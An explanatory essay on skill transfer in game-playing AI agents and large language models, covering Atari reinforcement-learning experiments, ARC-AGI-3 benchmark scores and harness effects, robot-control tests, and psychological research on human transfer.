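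They compared DQN with PPO (proximal policy optimization), which outputs probabilities of actions, whereas DQN estimates their value. After a stretch of play, the training program makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely and those that turned out worse less likely. "Proximal" refers to a limit on how far the probabilities may move in one update, so that a lucky rally doesn't change the whole strategy. PPO also estimates future reward, but only to judge which actions turned out better than expected.

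The scores below come from the last 200 games of each run, with the spread after the ± sign. A Pong score is the margin of victory. Standard preprocessing reduces every reward to +1, 0 or −1, so the other scores are probably closer to a count of hits than to the points on the screen.

| New game | Earlier game | DQN from scratch | DQN with earlier game | PPO from scratch | PPO with earlier game |
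|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Pong | 4.15 ± 0.8 | 4.90 ± 1.4 | 5.13 ± 0.4 | 4.73 ± 1.0 |
| Breakout | Space Invaders | 4.15 ± 0.8 | 5.45 ± 0.1 | 5.13 ± 0.4 | 5.06 ± 0.2 |
| Pong | Breakout | 11.78 ± 1.4 | 12.69 ± 0.4 | 2.12 ± 2.9 | −1.67 ± 0.6 |
| Pong | Space Invaders | 11.78 ± 1.4 | 5.89 ± 1.9 | 2.12 ± 2.9 | −2.05 ± 3.6 |
| Space Invaders | Breakout | 19.27 ± 2.1 | 19.29 ± 3.0 | 15.72 ± 0.3 | 15.17 ± 4.0 |
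| Space Invaders | Pong | 19.27 ± 2.1 | 20.17 ± 2.3 | 15.72 ± 0.3 | 16.82 ± 1.5 |

Transfer in DQN was positive, negligible or negative depending on the pair of games. Training on Breakout first raised its Pong score from 11.78 to 12.69, while training on Space Invaders first halved its Pong score from 11.78 to 5.89. Training on Breakout first made a negligible difference to its Space Invaders score (19.27 and 19.29).

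However, the positive example may be an accident. If the spreads describe differences between the three runs, the uncertainty in the gain from Breakout to Pong is

√((1.4² + 0.4²) / 3) ≈ 0.84

The gain of 0.91 is barely larger than this uncertainty, so three more runs could easily reverse it. The gain from Space Invaders to Breakout is about 2.8 times its uncertainty, which is suggestive for so few runs. The loss from Space Invaders to Pong is the most convincing effect in DQN's results, at about 4.3 times its uncertainty.

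Transfer mostly helped PPO less than DQN. PPO's scores fell in five of the six pairings, though some of the drops were tiny, and rose only in Space Invaders after Pong. A third algorithm, QR-DQN, which estimates a range of possible future rewards instead of an average, had small gains in most pairings. Its Pong score after Space Invaders dropped by only 1.39, so the two games alone don't explain DQN's large loss.

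Halvagal and colleagues think the difference between DQN and PPO comes from what each learns to treat as similar. They used each algorithm to train identical networks on a maze task until the networks reliably found the goal. The DQN network then responded similarly to positions that were equivalent in the maze's layout, such as mirror images, while the PPO network responded similarly to positions that called for the same next move. Knowledge of mirror symmetry can carry over to another game, but knowing which move to make at a particular position usually can't. The researchers also tested an algorithm that gathers experience like PPO but estimates values like DQN, and it behaved like DQN.

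The researchers call the link with transfer a correlation. They attribute the failure of transfer from Space Invaders to Pong to a change in symmetry, since the left and right halves of Space Invaders mirror each other, while Pong's top and bottom halves do. But Breakout has the same symmetry as Space Invaders, and training on it did not hurt DQN's performance at Pong. Something else must be involved, perhaps that Breakout and Pong both have a paddle and a ball.

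### Why longer training on the first game can hurt

Halvagal and colleagues found that training an agent on one game for 10 million steps helped it with a second game, but training it for 200 million steps made no difference or did harm. They ran the longer training only once per pair of games, so the result needs repeating. Still, it is a serious problem for the idea that an agent first masters one game, such as Breakout, and then transfers that skill to another, such as Pong.

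Researchers suspect *loss of plasticity*, a decline in a network's ability to learn anything new after long training, and have proposed several mechanisms for it. In most of these networks, a neuron outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If long training leaves a neuron with negative input on every screen, no learning signal reaches its weights, and it stays inactive in the next game too. Weights also tend to grow during training, so an adjustment that would have changed the network considerably early in training barely changes it later. A network with many inactive neurons and large weights may play Breakout very well and still learn Pong more slowly than a network with random weights.

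Loss of plasticity, a reduced ability to learn new tasks, is easy to confuse with catastrophic forgetting, the loss of skills learned earlier. If a network forgets Breakout because learning Pong changed its weights, it was still plastic enough to learn Pong. A network that has lost its plasticity may still play Breakout well but fail to learn Pong. Remedies for one problem can worsen the other. Freezing weights prevents forgetting but also stops those weights from learning, while resetting some weights restores the ability to learn but erases part of what the network had learned.

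Forgetting can also reduce transfer to the next game. When an agent starts Pong with a new output layer, that layer's first estimates are random, and their errors cause large changes in the layers below. These changes may destroy a useful feature, such as one that detects a moving ball, before the agent benefits from it. Progressive networks avoid both problems because the old weights cannot change and the added network starts with new ones. This may be why they helped in 8 of 12 games, while ordinary fine-tuning helped in 5. However, the network grows with every game.

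Loss of plasticity is one possible reason that 200 million training steps helped less than 10 million did. Another is that the longer-trained network may still learn well, but have features so specialized for Breakout that it must first unlearn them. Training the network on a simple new problem that resembles neither game could help distinguish these explanations. If it also learned this problem slowly, loss of plasticity would be the better explanation.

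### Small changes to a familiar game

Agents that fail when a familiar game changes slightly seem unlikely to transfer their skills to a new one. Delfosse and Blüml tested agents on altered versions of familiar games. One version of *Space Invaders* moves the shields that protect the player sideways by one to three pixels, which people often do not notice. A version of *Frostbite* stops the drifting ice floes that the player has to jump across. A version of *Kangaroo*, in which a mother kangaroo climbs to rescue her joey, removes every deadly monkey and coconut.

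Kangaroo agents had learned to collect points by punching enemies and to neglect the rescue. When the enemies are gone, such agents have nothing useful to do, although a person would find the rescue trivial. The Pong agents failed differently, because they pursued the intended goal but relied on the wrong cue, the enemy paddle.

The researchers also tested agents that receive a list of objects, in the tradition of schema networks. As expected, color changes hardly affected them. The best of these agents, which choose their moves with decision trees, lost about 20 percent of their overall score on the altered games, less than any pixel-based agent. But most gameplay changes still hurt the object-based agents badly. A list of objects therefore makes transfer easier but does not ensure that an agent learns the right rule about those objects.

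These tests allow no practice on the altered game, so they are strong evidence against zero-shot transfer in these agents, but they don't measure how fast the agents could adapt. Carmack's agents, for instance, played a forgotten game badly at first but relearned it quickly.

Keen Technologies has since reported a similar weakness outside simulation. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's robot, which plays games with a joystick. Even small differences between the conditions in which an agent learned and later played could significantly reduce its performance. The company had already found that an agent trained with a fixed camera could not transfer its skill to another set-up, and that the best agents from simulation played poorly when the controls responded with a delay. The robot's agents can keep learning as they play, which the researchers recommend.

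### Agents that start with a pretrained model

Several experiments in 2026 used agents that had learned from text and images before they saw a game. In *Conflict-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation in Aligned Action Spaces for Cross-Game Generalization*, Yi, Yang and colleagues (2026) began with Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights that can process pictures and written instructions. They trained it on three browser-style games and tested it on *Doodle Jump*, in which a creature bounces upward from platform to platform. The agent had not practiced *Doodle Jump* and chose its moves from screenshots and a written description of the task.

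Without any game training, the model reached the target height in 3 of 30 attempts. It never succeeded after training on *Breakout* alone or on *Cubefield* alone, a game about dodging blocks. It succeeded 6 times after training on *NS-Shaft*, in which the player lands on platforms, and 8 times after training on all three games together, with the corrections from each weighted equally.

The researchers suspected that training on the games produced contradictory habits, since a player should steer toward the shapes on the screen in *NS-Shaft* but away from them in *Cubefield*. They measured how well a model trained on each game predicted the right moves in the others, and gave less weight to corrections from games that conflicted with the rest. *NS-Shaft* received nearly eight times the weight of *Cubefield*. The resulting agent succeeded in 24 of 30 attempts at *Doodle Jump*, even though the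 researchers had used no data from that game to set the weights. It never succeeded when they froze its view at the first screen, so it was responding to the game rather than repeating a lucky sequence of moves.

In a second test, on a jumping game called *GeoDash*, the final agent succeeded in 26 of 30 attempts and the original model in none. This result is less impressive than it looks, because a program that jumped at regular intervals without using any input from the screen succeeded in 16. An agent trained on the source game most similar to *GeoDash* succeeded in 14, so its score does not show that it learned a transferable skill from that game.

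Yi and colleagues also tested Pac-Man. After the training on Breakout, *NS-Shaft* and *Cubefield*, the model's average progress toward the goals in Pac-Man was 12.7 percentage points higher than the original model's. This may be the closest anyone has come to a positive result for the popular example, since Breakout, like Pong, has a ball and a paddle. But unlike a Pong-trained DQN, the agent could read what the controls did, had already been trained on a great many pictures, and played a game that paused while it chose each move.

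Gains tended to shrink as the new game's actions and dynamics became less similar to those of the source games, but similarity predicted individual gains poorly. By the researchers' measure, *Edge Surf*, a game about avoiding obstacles, was about as distant from the source games as Pac-Man (0.336 and 0.339), yet its gain of 46.9 points was nearly four times as large. The researchers attribute this to the close match between dodging in *Edge Surf* and the steering the agent had learned. The explanation is plausible, but it came after the result, and a good measure of distance would have predicted the larger gain.

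Transfer looks less promising without a method for handling conflicts. *Gym-V* (2026) trained agents that see images on one of four games at a time and tested them on all four. Most gains were in the game an agent had trained on. Several of the training games helped agents play *FrozenLake*, where the player crosses a grid without falling into holes, but training on *FrozenLake* hurt performance at the number puzzle *2048*. *Gym-V* also found that, in a related set of single-step puzzles, negative transfer was worst when agents used a default strategy that had worked in training but was wrong for the new task.

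In those puzzles, training on broad categories helped with other categories more than training on narrow ones did. *Gym-V* measures this by adding up the improvements across all the tests, which gave 33.1 for a category of varied cognitive tasks and 17.1 for geometry. However, the sum counts every loss as zero. A category that raised one score by 10 points and lowered three others by 10 would get the same total as one that raised one score by 10 and lowered none, though the difference matters a great deal to someone choosing how to train a general agent.

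### How much depends on the method

The effect of transfer can depend on the learning method, even when the tasks stay the same. *A Controlled Study of Double DQN and Dueling DQN Under Cross-Environment Transfer* (2026) trained two variants of DQN to balance a pole on a cart and then to land a spacecraft. Double DQN uses a second network to avoid overestimating the value of actions. Dueling DQN estimates the value of a situation separately from the advantage of each action. With the same settings and the same layers carried over, Double DQN learned to land about as well as it did from scratch, while Dueling DQN did worse than from scratch and trained unstably.

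It is therefore risky to generalize from a failed transfer between two games to deep learning as a whole. The results varied with the algorithm (DQN or PPO), the length of training on the first game, and, in the *Doodle Jump* test, whether the weights were equal or adjusted. Earlier games seemed to harm PPO's Pong scores but help in the 41-game pretraining, so neither result alone shows whether earlier games help in general.

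The popular claim is still roughly right about an agent that has learned one game from pixels. That training usually helps little in the next game and sometimes hurts, and the agent often can't cope with a small change to the game it knows. Researchers found larger benefits when the agent had trained on closely related tasks, had pretrained on many games or on text and images, or had received a description in terms of objects. No agent in these experiments mastered one game and then learned a very different one as quickly as a person does. But the agents with broad pretraining were small by current standards, and the Pac-Man test started from a model that had learned from text and images, so the next question is what much larger models of that kind can transfer.

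## Transfer experiments with large language models

The best-known test of how large language models handle unfamiliar tasks is ARC-AGI-3, a collection of 135 small games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Every leading model scored below 1 percent at the time, but OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent in November. Better models account for much of the rise, as do changes in what the testing software let models remember. A high score does not by itself show that skills transfer between games, because a model can master each unfamiliar game without help from the earlier ones.

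### Games without instructions

Each game is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell, and nothing happens until the player acts. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. For instance, one key might rotate a shape, and the player might have to discover that rotating it to match an outline elsewhere opens the exit. The first level is an easy tutorial without words, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught.

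According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, the designers relied only on very basic knowledge, such as that objects persist, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. They left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so a model could not win with facts it had read.

The designers also tried to keep one game from helping with another. They checked whether a single program could solve two games while being at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. Suppose each separate solution takes 100 lines. If a 100-line program can solve both games, they are probably too similar. If the shortest joint program takes 150 lines, the games pass, although their solutions still have a good deal in common. The check therefore limits transfer between games but doesn't eliminate it.

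In San Francisco, 486 members of the public tried 414 candidate games. Ten people attempted each game, and ARC Prize considered it for the test only if at least two of them completed every level on their first encounter. ARC Prize often states that humans can solve 100 percent of the games, which means that at least two people solved each one. A typical person would probably fail several.

### How the score works

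The score for a level compares the number of actions the AI took with the number a capable human tester took:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason between them for any length of time. If the human needed 10 actions and the AI needed 100, the score is (10/100)² = 0.01, or 1 percent. Squaring the ratio heavily penalizes blind trial and error. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25 percent, rather than the 50 percent it would score without squaring.

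According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, a level score could not exceed 100 percent at launch, and the human baseline came from the second-best of the ten testers. By April the foundation had switched to a tester near the middle of those who completed the level, such as the third-best of four or five. It also raised the limit on level scores to 115 percent, so that one very efficient level can make up for a slightly inefficient one. The score for a whole game still can't exceed 100 percent.

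Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. An agent that matches the human on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40 percent. An agent that finishes the whole game but always takes twice as many actions as the human scores only 25 percent, although it has clearly learned to play. A middling score can therefore come from getting stuck or from being slow.

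A score below 1 percent is less ambiguous. A model that matched the human on only the first level of every five-level game would score 6.7 percent. So the models of March 2026 must have failed most of the tutorial levels or completed them very inefficiently, and they can hardly ever have got much further.

### From below 1 percent to 100 percent

ARC Prize's *Results* lists one score per model and does not name the harness, the software that manages a model's memory, tools and actions during a test. But ARC Prize has tested several recent models with two harnesses. The standard harness works the same way for every model and lets each one carry forward the notes it writes. The other, called a provider adapter, uses the model maker's settings to preserve the model's reasoning from one move to the next. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) draws on the results ARC Prize announced on December 4 to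 report scores with both harnesses for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, and with the standard harness for Claude Fable 5.2.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 | 0.1% to 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
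| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The 97.7 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from the results page and presumably belongs in the last column, because the page's figures for the other recent models match their adapter scores.

Much of the news coverage in September compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the two scores came from different harnesses, and admitted that TNW had made the same comparison. With the standard harness for both, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still a very large gain for two months. With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of the levels, according to ARC Prize.

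The results page also contains an accidental transfer experiment. ARC-AGI-2, the previous test in the series, gives a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. Skill at these puzzles often did not carry over to the games, even though both tests use colored grids and unstated rules. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 percent on the puzzles but 7.8 percent on the games, and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7 percent and 2.55 percent.

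One explanation is that solving a puzzle on a page requires neither exploration nor working out the goal. Another is that some models had in effect practiced the puzzles. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper suggests that leading models had trained on large numbers of ARC-style puzzles, by accident or on purpose. It reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, given grids of bare numbers, used the correct ARC color for each number in its reasoning without being told which colors the numbers stood for. A skill that comes from so much practice on one format may not help much with another. GPT-5.6 also had a problem with its memory.

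### Why memory makes so much difference

OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol scored low on ARC-AGI-3, because the model had already solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of the low score to the harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again on every turn.

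Suppose the model generates the hypothesis that a shape must match an outline, and it presses a key to test whether the shape rotates. On its next turn, its input includes the key press and the rotated shape, but not the hypothesis, unless the model wrote it down. It may generate the same hypothesis again, or it may start on a different one and never finish testing either.

The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record could hold about 42 screens. A model could therefore lose what it had learned on the first level by the time it reached the third, although later levels in these games depend on earlier ones.

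OpenAI kept the model's reasoning between moves and, instead of deleting old messages, had the model summarize older material, a method called *compaction*. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48 percent, so the changes brought the model within about ten points of that average. The public games are easier than the private ones used for the official scores, so the 38.3 percent isn't comparable to the official 7.8 percent.

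ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra support OpenAI's explanation. ARC Prize varied the model's reasoning effort, which controls how much it thinks before answering. With the standard harness, raising the effort from medium to the maximum increased the score from 38.6 to 62.7 percent. With reasoning preserved, the same change made almost no difference (98.4 and 98.6 percent). TNW reports that the model still scored 96.7 percent with reasoning effort set to none. In the standard harness, the model probably used most of the extra thinking to work out again what it had already understood about the game and lost.

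This would also explain why the higher-scoring run cost less. The run that scored 99.9 percent cost $18,817, while the best run with the standard harness cost $26,098. A model that retains the rules of a game needs fewer moves and less text per move.

People disagree about which score to use. ARC Prize wants a single harness so that it can compare companies fairly. François Chollet, who designed the test, rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him as conceding "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings. He thinks this is acceptable if the settings and the cost are public.

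The higher score seems a fairer measure of whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game, because the settings contain no information about the games and human testers could remember their own thoughts from one move to the next. The standard score measures how well a model plays when it has to rely on its own notes, which is also a useful skill. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by about 11 points on the standard harness but scores slightly lower when both keep their reasoning.

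The failures of March 2026 were weaker evidence than they seemed. The most capable general systems of the day had failed at games they had never seen, which is a highly informative kind of failure. Yet within six months another model had a nearly perfect score, and some of the original gap may have come from the software around the models. Better models must still account for a large part of the rise, because GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, while GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent without depending on OpenAI's memory settings.

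### Harnesses with human ideas in them

A harness can also contain its builders' ideas about how to play, in which case a high score is partly due to those ideas. Before the launch, the foundation worked with researchers at Duke University whose harness let a model write Python code to search the record of its own moves. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent with this harness on a variant of one game, TR87, and 0 percent without it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0 percent with or without the harness.

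The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that the success of such harnesses on games their builders have seen doesn't carry over to unseen ones. The Decoder likewise described the first game as known and the second as unfamiliar. But the paper names three games that the harness builders were targeting, and neither TR87 nor BP35 is among them. It adds that the builders didn't have access to the full public set at the time. If that is right, the harness worked on one new game and failed on another, which is inconsistent transfer rather than none.

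The 97.1 percent score also shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grid and operate the controls, so something else must have caused its score of 0 percent without the harness. A better way to look up its own history was apparently enough to fix the problem, at least in that game.

By July, several agents with elaborate harnesses had scored between 99 and 100 percent on the public games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Some of them had the model write a small program that simulated the game, then used the program to plan. One agent, Retrodict, had to check its guesses about the rules against the recorded history before acting on them. These scores are poor evidence of general learning, because anyone can study the public games in advance. To make this point, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100 percent on them by replaying human moves.

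Systems built specifically for ARC-AGI-3 have also achieved higher scores on games their makers could not see. Tufa Labs won a preview contest in August 2025 with 12.58 percent, using a small network that learned which actions change the screen. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition with 72.56 percent, though on a different set of games.

The ideas behind the harnesses may matter more than their scores, because models seem to be acquiring them. The paper had predicted this because step-by-step reasoning also began as an external technique and later became part of the models. In September, ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track events. Neither of ARC Prize's harnesses is a hand-built strategy for doing this. An engineer's trick for one benchmark can become, a year later, something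 the model does unprompted in any game, so it is hard to keep a model's intelligence separate from that of its engineers for long.

### What the scores measure

A network with random weights would get almost nowhere in ARC-AGI-3, because the designers removed any level beyond the tutorials that random play could beat. DQN needed weeks of practice for each Atari game, so it would run out of actions when it had hardly begun to learn. GPT-6 Astra can master a new game in fewer moves than most people need, and that ability came from its earlier training. In that broad sense, the result is strong positive transfer. Believers in scale also predicted this result, since the model needed very little experience to adapt to a new task compared with learning it from scratch.

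It is harder to tell what in the training helped. Developers can learn the format from the 25 public games, and a company could generate thousands of similar games and train on them. The private games are harder and use mostly different mechanics, so memorized solutions would be useless, but general habits, such as trying every key once before doing anything else, would still help. The same score could reflect near transfer, if the model picked up such habits from thousands of similar games, or the much more impressive far transfer, if it picked them up from textbooks, computer code and ordinary conversation.

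Transfer also happens within each game, because the fifth level may require something the player worked out on the second. The models do this by in-context learning, with no change to their weights. A perfect score is good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can transfer what it learns from one level to another.

ARC-AGI-3 does not measure whether a skill learned in one game helps with another, which is what the Pong and Pac-Man example is about. In the standard harness, a model keeps its notes for only one game, and the designers deliberately chose games with little in common. A model could therefore score 100 percent without learning anything in one game that it could use in the next.

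The human testers could learn from one game to the next, since they played about nine in each 90-minute session. By the ninth, they knew there would be no instructions, the first level would be easy and it helps to press every key. The human baseline probably includes some benefit from this, which makes the models' scores a little more impressive. The foundation's records might show whether people got faster during a session.

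A direct test would be fairly easy to set up. One copy of a model would play game A, keep its reasoning and notes, and then play game B. Another copy would play only game B. If the first copy needed 60 actions for game B and the second needed 80, the ratio would be 0.75, which indicates positive transfer. The testers would need some pairs of games that share a rule and some that share none, to check whether the benefit comes only from getting used to the format.

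### Training on one skill and testing another

Researchers have come closer to such a test by training a model on one kind of task and testing it on another. In Gym-V, for example, broad training carried over to other puzzles better than narrow training did, which fits the idea that variety produces transfer. But the models in such studies are small, and much larger ones may behave differently.

Some experiments have found that training on games improves a model's mathematics. In *SPIRAL* (2025), Liu, Guertler and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 4 billion weights by having it play simple games against itself. One was Kuhn poker, a three-card game in which players bet on who holds the higher card. Training on this game alone improved the model's results on mathematics tests by 8.6 percent, although the training contained no mathematics problems. The researchers found that the model used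 some of the same methods in mathematics that it had developed in poker, such as calculating expected values and working through cases one at a time. In *Play to Generalize* (2025), Xie, Ma and colleagues reported that a model that can process images became better at visual mathematics problems after practice at games such as Snake.

Higher algebra scores after training on a card game may not be evidence of far transfer, even though the two tasks seem to have little in common. Some Qwen models improve at mathematics even after training that should teach them nothing. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues rewarded one of these models at random, whether or not its answers to mathematics problems were right. Its score on a standard test rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards often failed to improve models from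 other families. The Qwen model had apparently picked up useful habits in pretraining, and the extra training made it use them more.

Poker may likewise have only brought out mathematical skill that the model already had. The same doubt applies to the walking robots that benefited from Wikipedia, because they benefited at least as much from meaningless symbols. Researchers could check the poker result by training another copy of the model on poker with random rewards and seeing whether its mathematics improves as much.

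Transfer in the other direction seems to depend on how the model learned its mathematics. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues examined more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning. Most of those that did well at mathematics did not transfer their gains to other areas. The researchers then trained versions of a single model on mathematics alone. Those trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded right answers, generalized well to other subjects, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often lost some of their general abilities. Because every version was trained on the same subject, the difference came from the training method, much as it did with DQN and PPO in the Atari experiments.

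### Language models that control robots

Controlling a robot is a more demanding test of what text, code and pictures can teach, because a model can read about grasping without having done it. In a test that the company Artificial Analysis released on November 25, nine language models controlled a simulated humanoid robot by writing and running code, while a separate controller kept it balanced. Each model had five practice runs per task and could save instructions for itself before being tested in scenes with different layouts and lighting. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 71.0 out of 100 and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 57.5. All nine models got full marks for steering the robot through a warehouse without moving any packages. But every model practiced, so the scores don't show how much the practice contributed.

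No model got a single item into the washing machine, so the household assistant that has to take on the laundry would have failed. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the robots placed five dishes in the rack. Grasping was the usual problem. Every time a robot put a box on a shelf, it had pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers.

Knowledge of where to go may transfer from text while knowledge of how to grip doesn't, since people write down directions far more often than they describe the pressure of their fingertips. But the controls could also have caused the gripping failures. In a separate experiment, the company Robocurve had Astra use real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. Astra succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original control software, and in all 10 with software that let it adjust speeds and send several commands at once. As in ARC-AGI-3, the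 software between the model and the task was partly responsible for a failure that looked like a missing skill.

### Video games nobody has prepared for

GPT-6.2 Astra completed the private games in ARC-AGI-3, which are simple video games it had never seen, at least as efficiently as capable human testers. In 2026, Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games at New York University, and his colleagues argued that AI cannot master a video game it has never seen, which is no longer literally true.

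The argument is stronger for commercial games. An ARC-AGI-3 game usually takes a few minutes, has a handful of controls and doesn't advance until the player acts. A commercial game may take 40 hours, be set in a three-dimensional world and have mistakes whose consequences appear much later. Success at ARC-AGI-2's puzzles didn't guarantee success at ARC-AGI-3's games, and success at those games doesn't guarantee success at commercial ones.

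Commercial games also provide some evidence. OpenAI points to a recording in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomized daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's training data ended. That comes close to what Togelius and his colleagues thought impossible. However, the game is the sequel to a popular one that players have discussed at length online, so the model probably knew most of what it needed. A person who had played the first game would have the same advantage, and most people would count that person's success as transfer.

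This evidence doesn't cover games that keep running while the model thinks. ARC-AGI-3 is turn-based by design, so that it tests reasoning instead of reflexes, and in the experiment by Yi and colleagues, the Pac-Man game paused while the model chose its move. At 60 frames a second, a model that thinks for three seconds misses 180 frames, and a ghost could easily catch Pac-Man in that time. Even with the better controls, Astra took about four minutes to stand three bottles upright. A model might get around this delay by writing a fast program to play for it, as the models in the humanoid test did to move the robot. But it would have to learn the new game well enough to write that program, which may be harder than playing.

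None of these results shows learning that lasts from one game to the next either. John Carmack's proposed cycle of games, with an unfamiliar game added at the end, would suit language models well, because a model could keep notes of any kind from one game to the next. Some agents already have the tools to do this. One from NVIDIA on the ARC Prize community leaderboard writes reusable code and saves what it has learned in files. But the leaderboard gives only an overall score and does not compare the agent with the same agent starting each game with empty files. The foundation's next test, ARC-AGI-4, will probably not include that comparison, since Faisal reports that it will focus on tasks that require inventing new ideas.

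## How well people transfer skills

Psychologists have tested skill transfer in people since 1901 and have found much less of it than most of us would expect. This matters because the claim that AGI needs skill transfer is based on human examples. Demis Hassabis carries ideas from one board game to another, and the imagined Pong player already has some of the skills needed for Pac-Man. If people do this routinely, a machine that can't do it lacks a basic part of human intelligence.

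### Shared elements

When Thorndike and Woodworth wrote *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, many educators believed that Latin or geometry strengthened the whole mind, as exercise strengthens a muscle. Thorndike and Woodworth tested the much more modest idea that practice in estimating the areas of some shapes improves estimates of others. Six people estimated the areas of paper shapes, using a card with squares of 1, 25 and 100 square centimeters for reference. Each person then practiced on rectangles, seeing the right answer after every guess, until their average error was 4 square centimeters or less. Finally, they estimated the original shapes again, including triangles, circles and irregular figures about as large as the rectangles.

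Four of the six people improved on the other shapes and two got worse. Only one improved greatly, from an average error of 28.0 square centimeters to 5.2. All six made larger errors on these shapes than they had at the end of practice, and five did worse even on the familiar rectangles once nobody was correcting them.

Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task probably improves another only where the two share *identical elements*. The person who improved most had noticed a consistent error in their guesses and learned to correct for it, a habit that works as well for triangles as for rectangles. Most of what the others learned seems to have been specific to the practice sessions.

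The study tested only six people and had no comparison group that took the test twice without practicing, so some of the changes may be chance. The theory is also hard to disprove, because whenever a skill transfers, someone can find an element that the two tasks share. In 1908 the psychologist Charles Judd had boys throw darts at a target under water, where refraction made it appear out of place. Boys who had learned about refraction did no better than the others at first, but they adapted better when Judd changed the depth. The shared element was an abstract principle, much like the heuristics that Hassabis takes from one board game to another.

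### A useful story that people don't use

People can also know the right principle and fail to use it. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave people a puzzle about a patient with an inoperable stomach tumor. Strong rays would destroy the tumor but also the healthy tissue in their path, while weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumor.

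Some people first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads are mined so that a small group can pass but a whole army would set off the mines. He sends small groups along different roads, and they all reach the fortress at once.

According to Pedone et al.'s (2001) summary of these experiments and a second series from 1983, about 10 percent of people found the solution without a story. About 30 percent found it after reading about the fortress, and roughly another 50 percent after the experimenter suggested using the story. So the story could help about 70 percent of people beyond those who would have succeeded anyway, but fewer than a third of them (20 percent of all people) used it without a hint. Bauernschmidt later confirmed in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* that a hint makes a significant difference.

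Most people could apply the story but didn't notice that it was relevant. In their 1983 experiments, Gick and Holyoak found that people were more likely to use the solution unprompted after comparing two different stories that shared it. Rohin Shah similarly thinks that varied examples make it harder for neural networks to rely on superficial details.

Douglas Detterman, a psychologist who studied intelligence, was not impressed by transfer that needs a hint. In *The Case for the Prosecution* (Detterman, 1993), he argued that significant transfer is rare and that people mostly learn what they are taught. His advice to educators, quoted by Econlib (2011), was "if you want people to learn something, teach it to them". An Econlib reader objected that nobody can directly teach a student to come up with a new economic theory. This objection matters for AGI because AGI would have to handle tasks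 that nobody yet knows how to do.

Researchers disagree partly because they use the word "transfer" for many different things. Barnett and Ceci, in *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), classified transfer along nine dimensions. Three concern what was learned and how it is tested. The other six concern how much the new situation differs in subject, place, time, purpose, social setting and format. They considered it a mistake to estimate one effect size for all far transfer, because the evidence is substantial under some conditions and missing under others.

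In the fortress experiment, people typically got the puzzle in the same session as the story, so the main difference between them was the subject. Most people missed the connection. Going from Pong to Pac-Man changes the subject less but requires a different skill. A good score on one of these transfer tests is weak evidence of a good score on the other.

### Chess, music and brain training

Chess, music lessons and memory exercises are supposed to make children better at schoolwork or reasoning, which would be far transfer. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, pooled the experiments on children and teenagers. The effects below are in standard deviations. One standard deviation is 15 points on an IQ scale, so the overall effect of chess is about 5 points.

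| Training | All studies | Compared with children who did nothing special | Compared with children who did another activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.34 | – | 0.10 (one study) |
| Music | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
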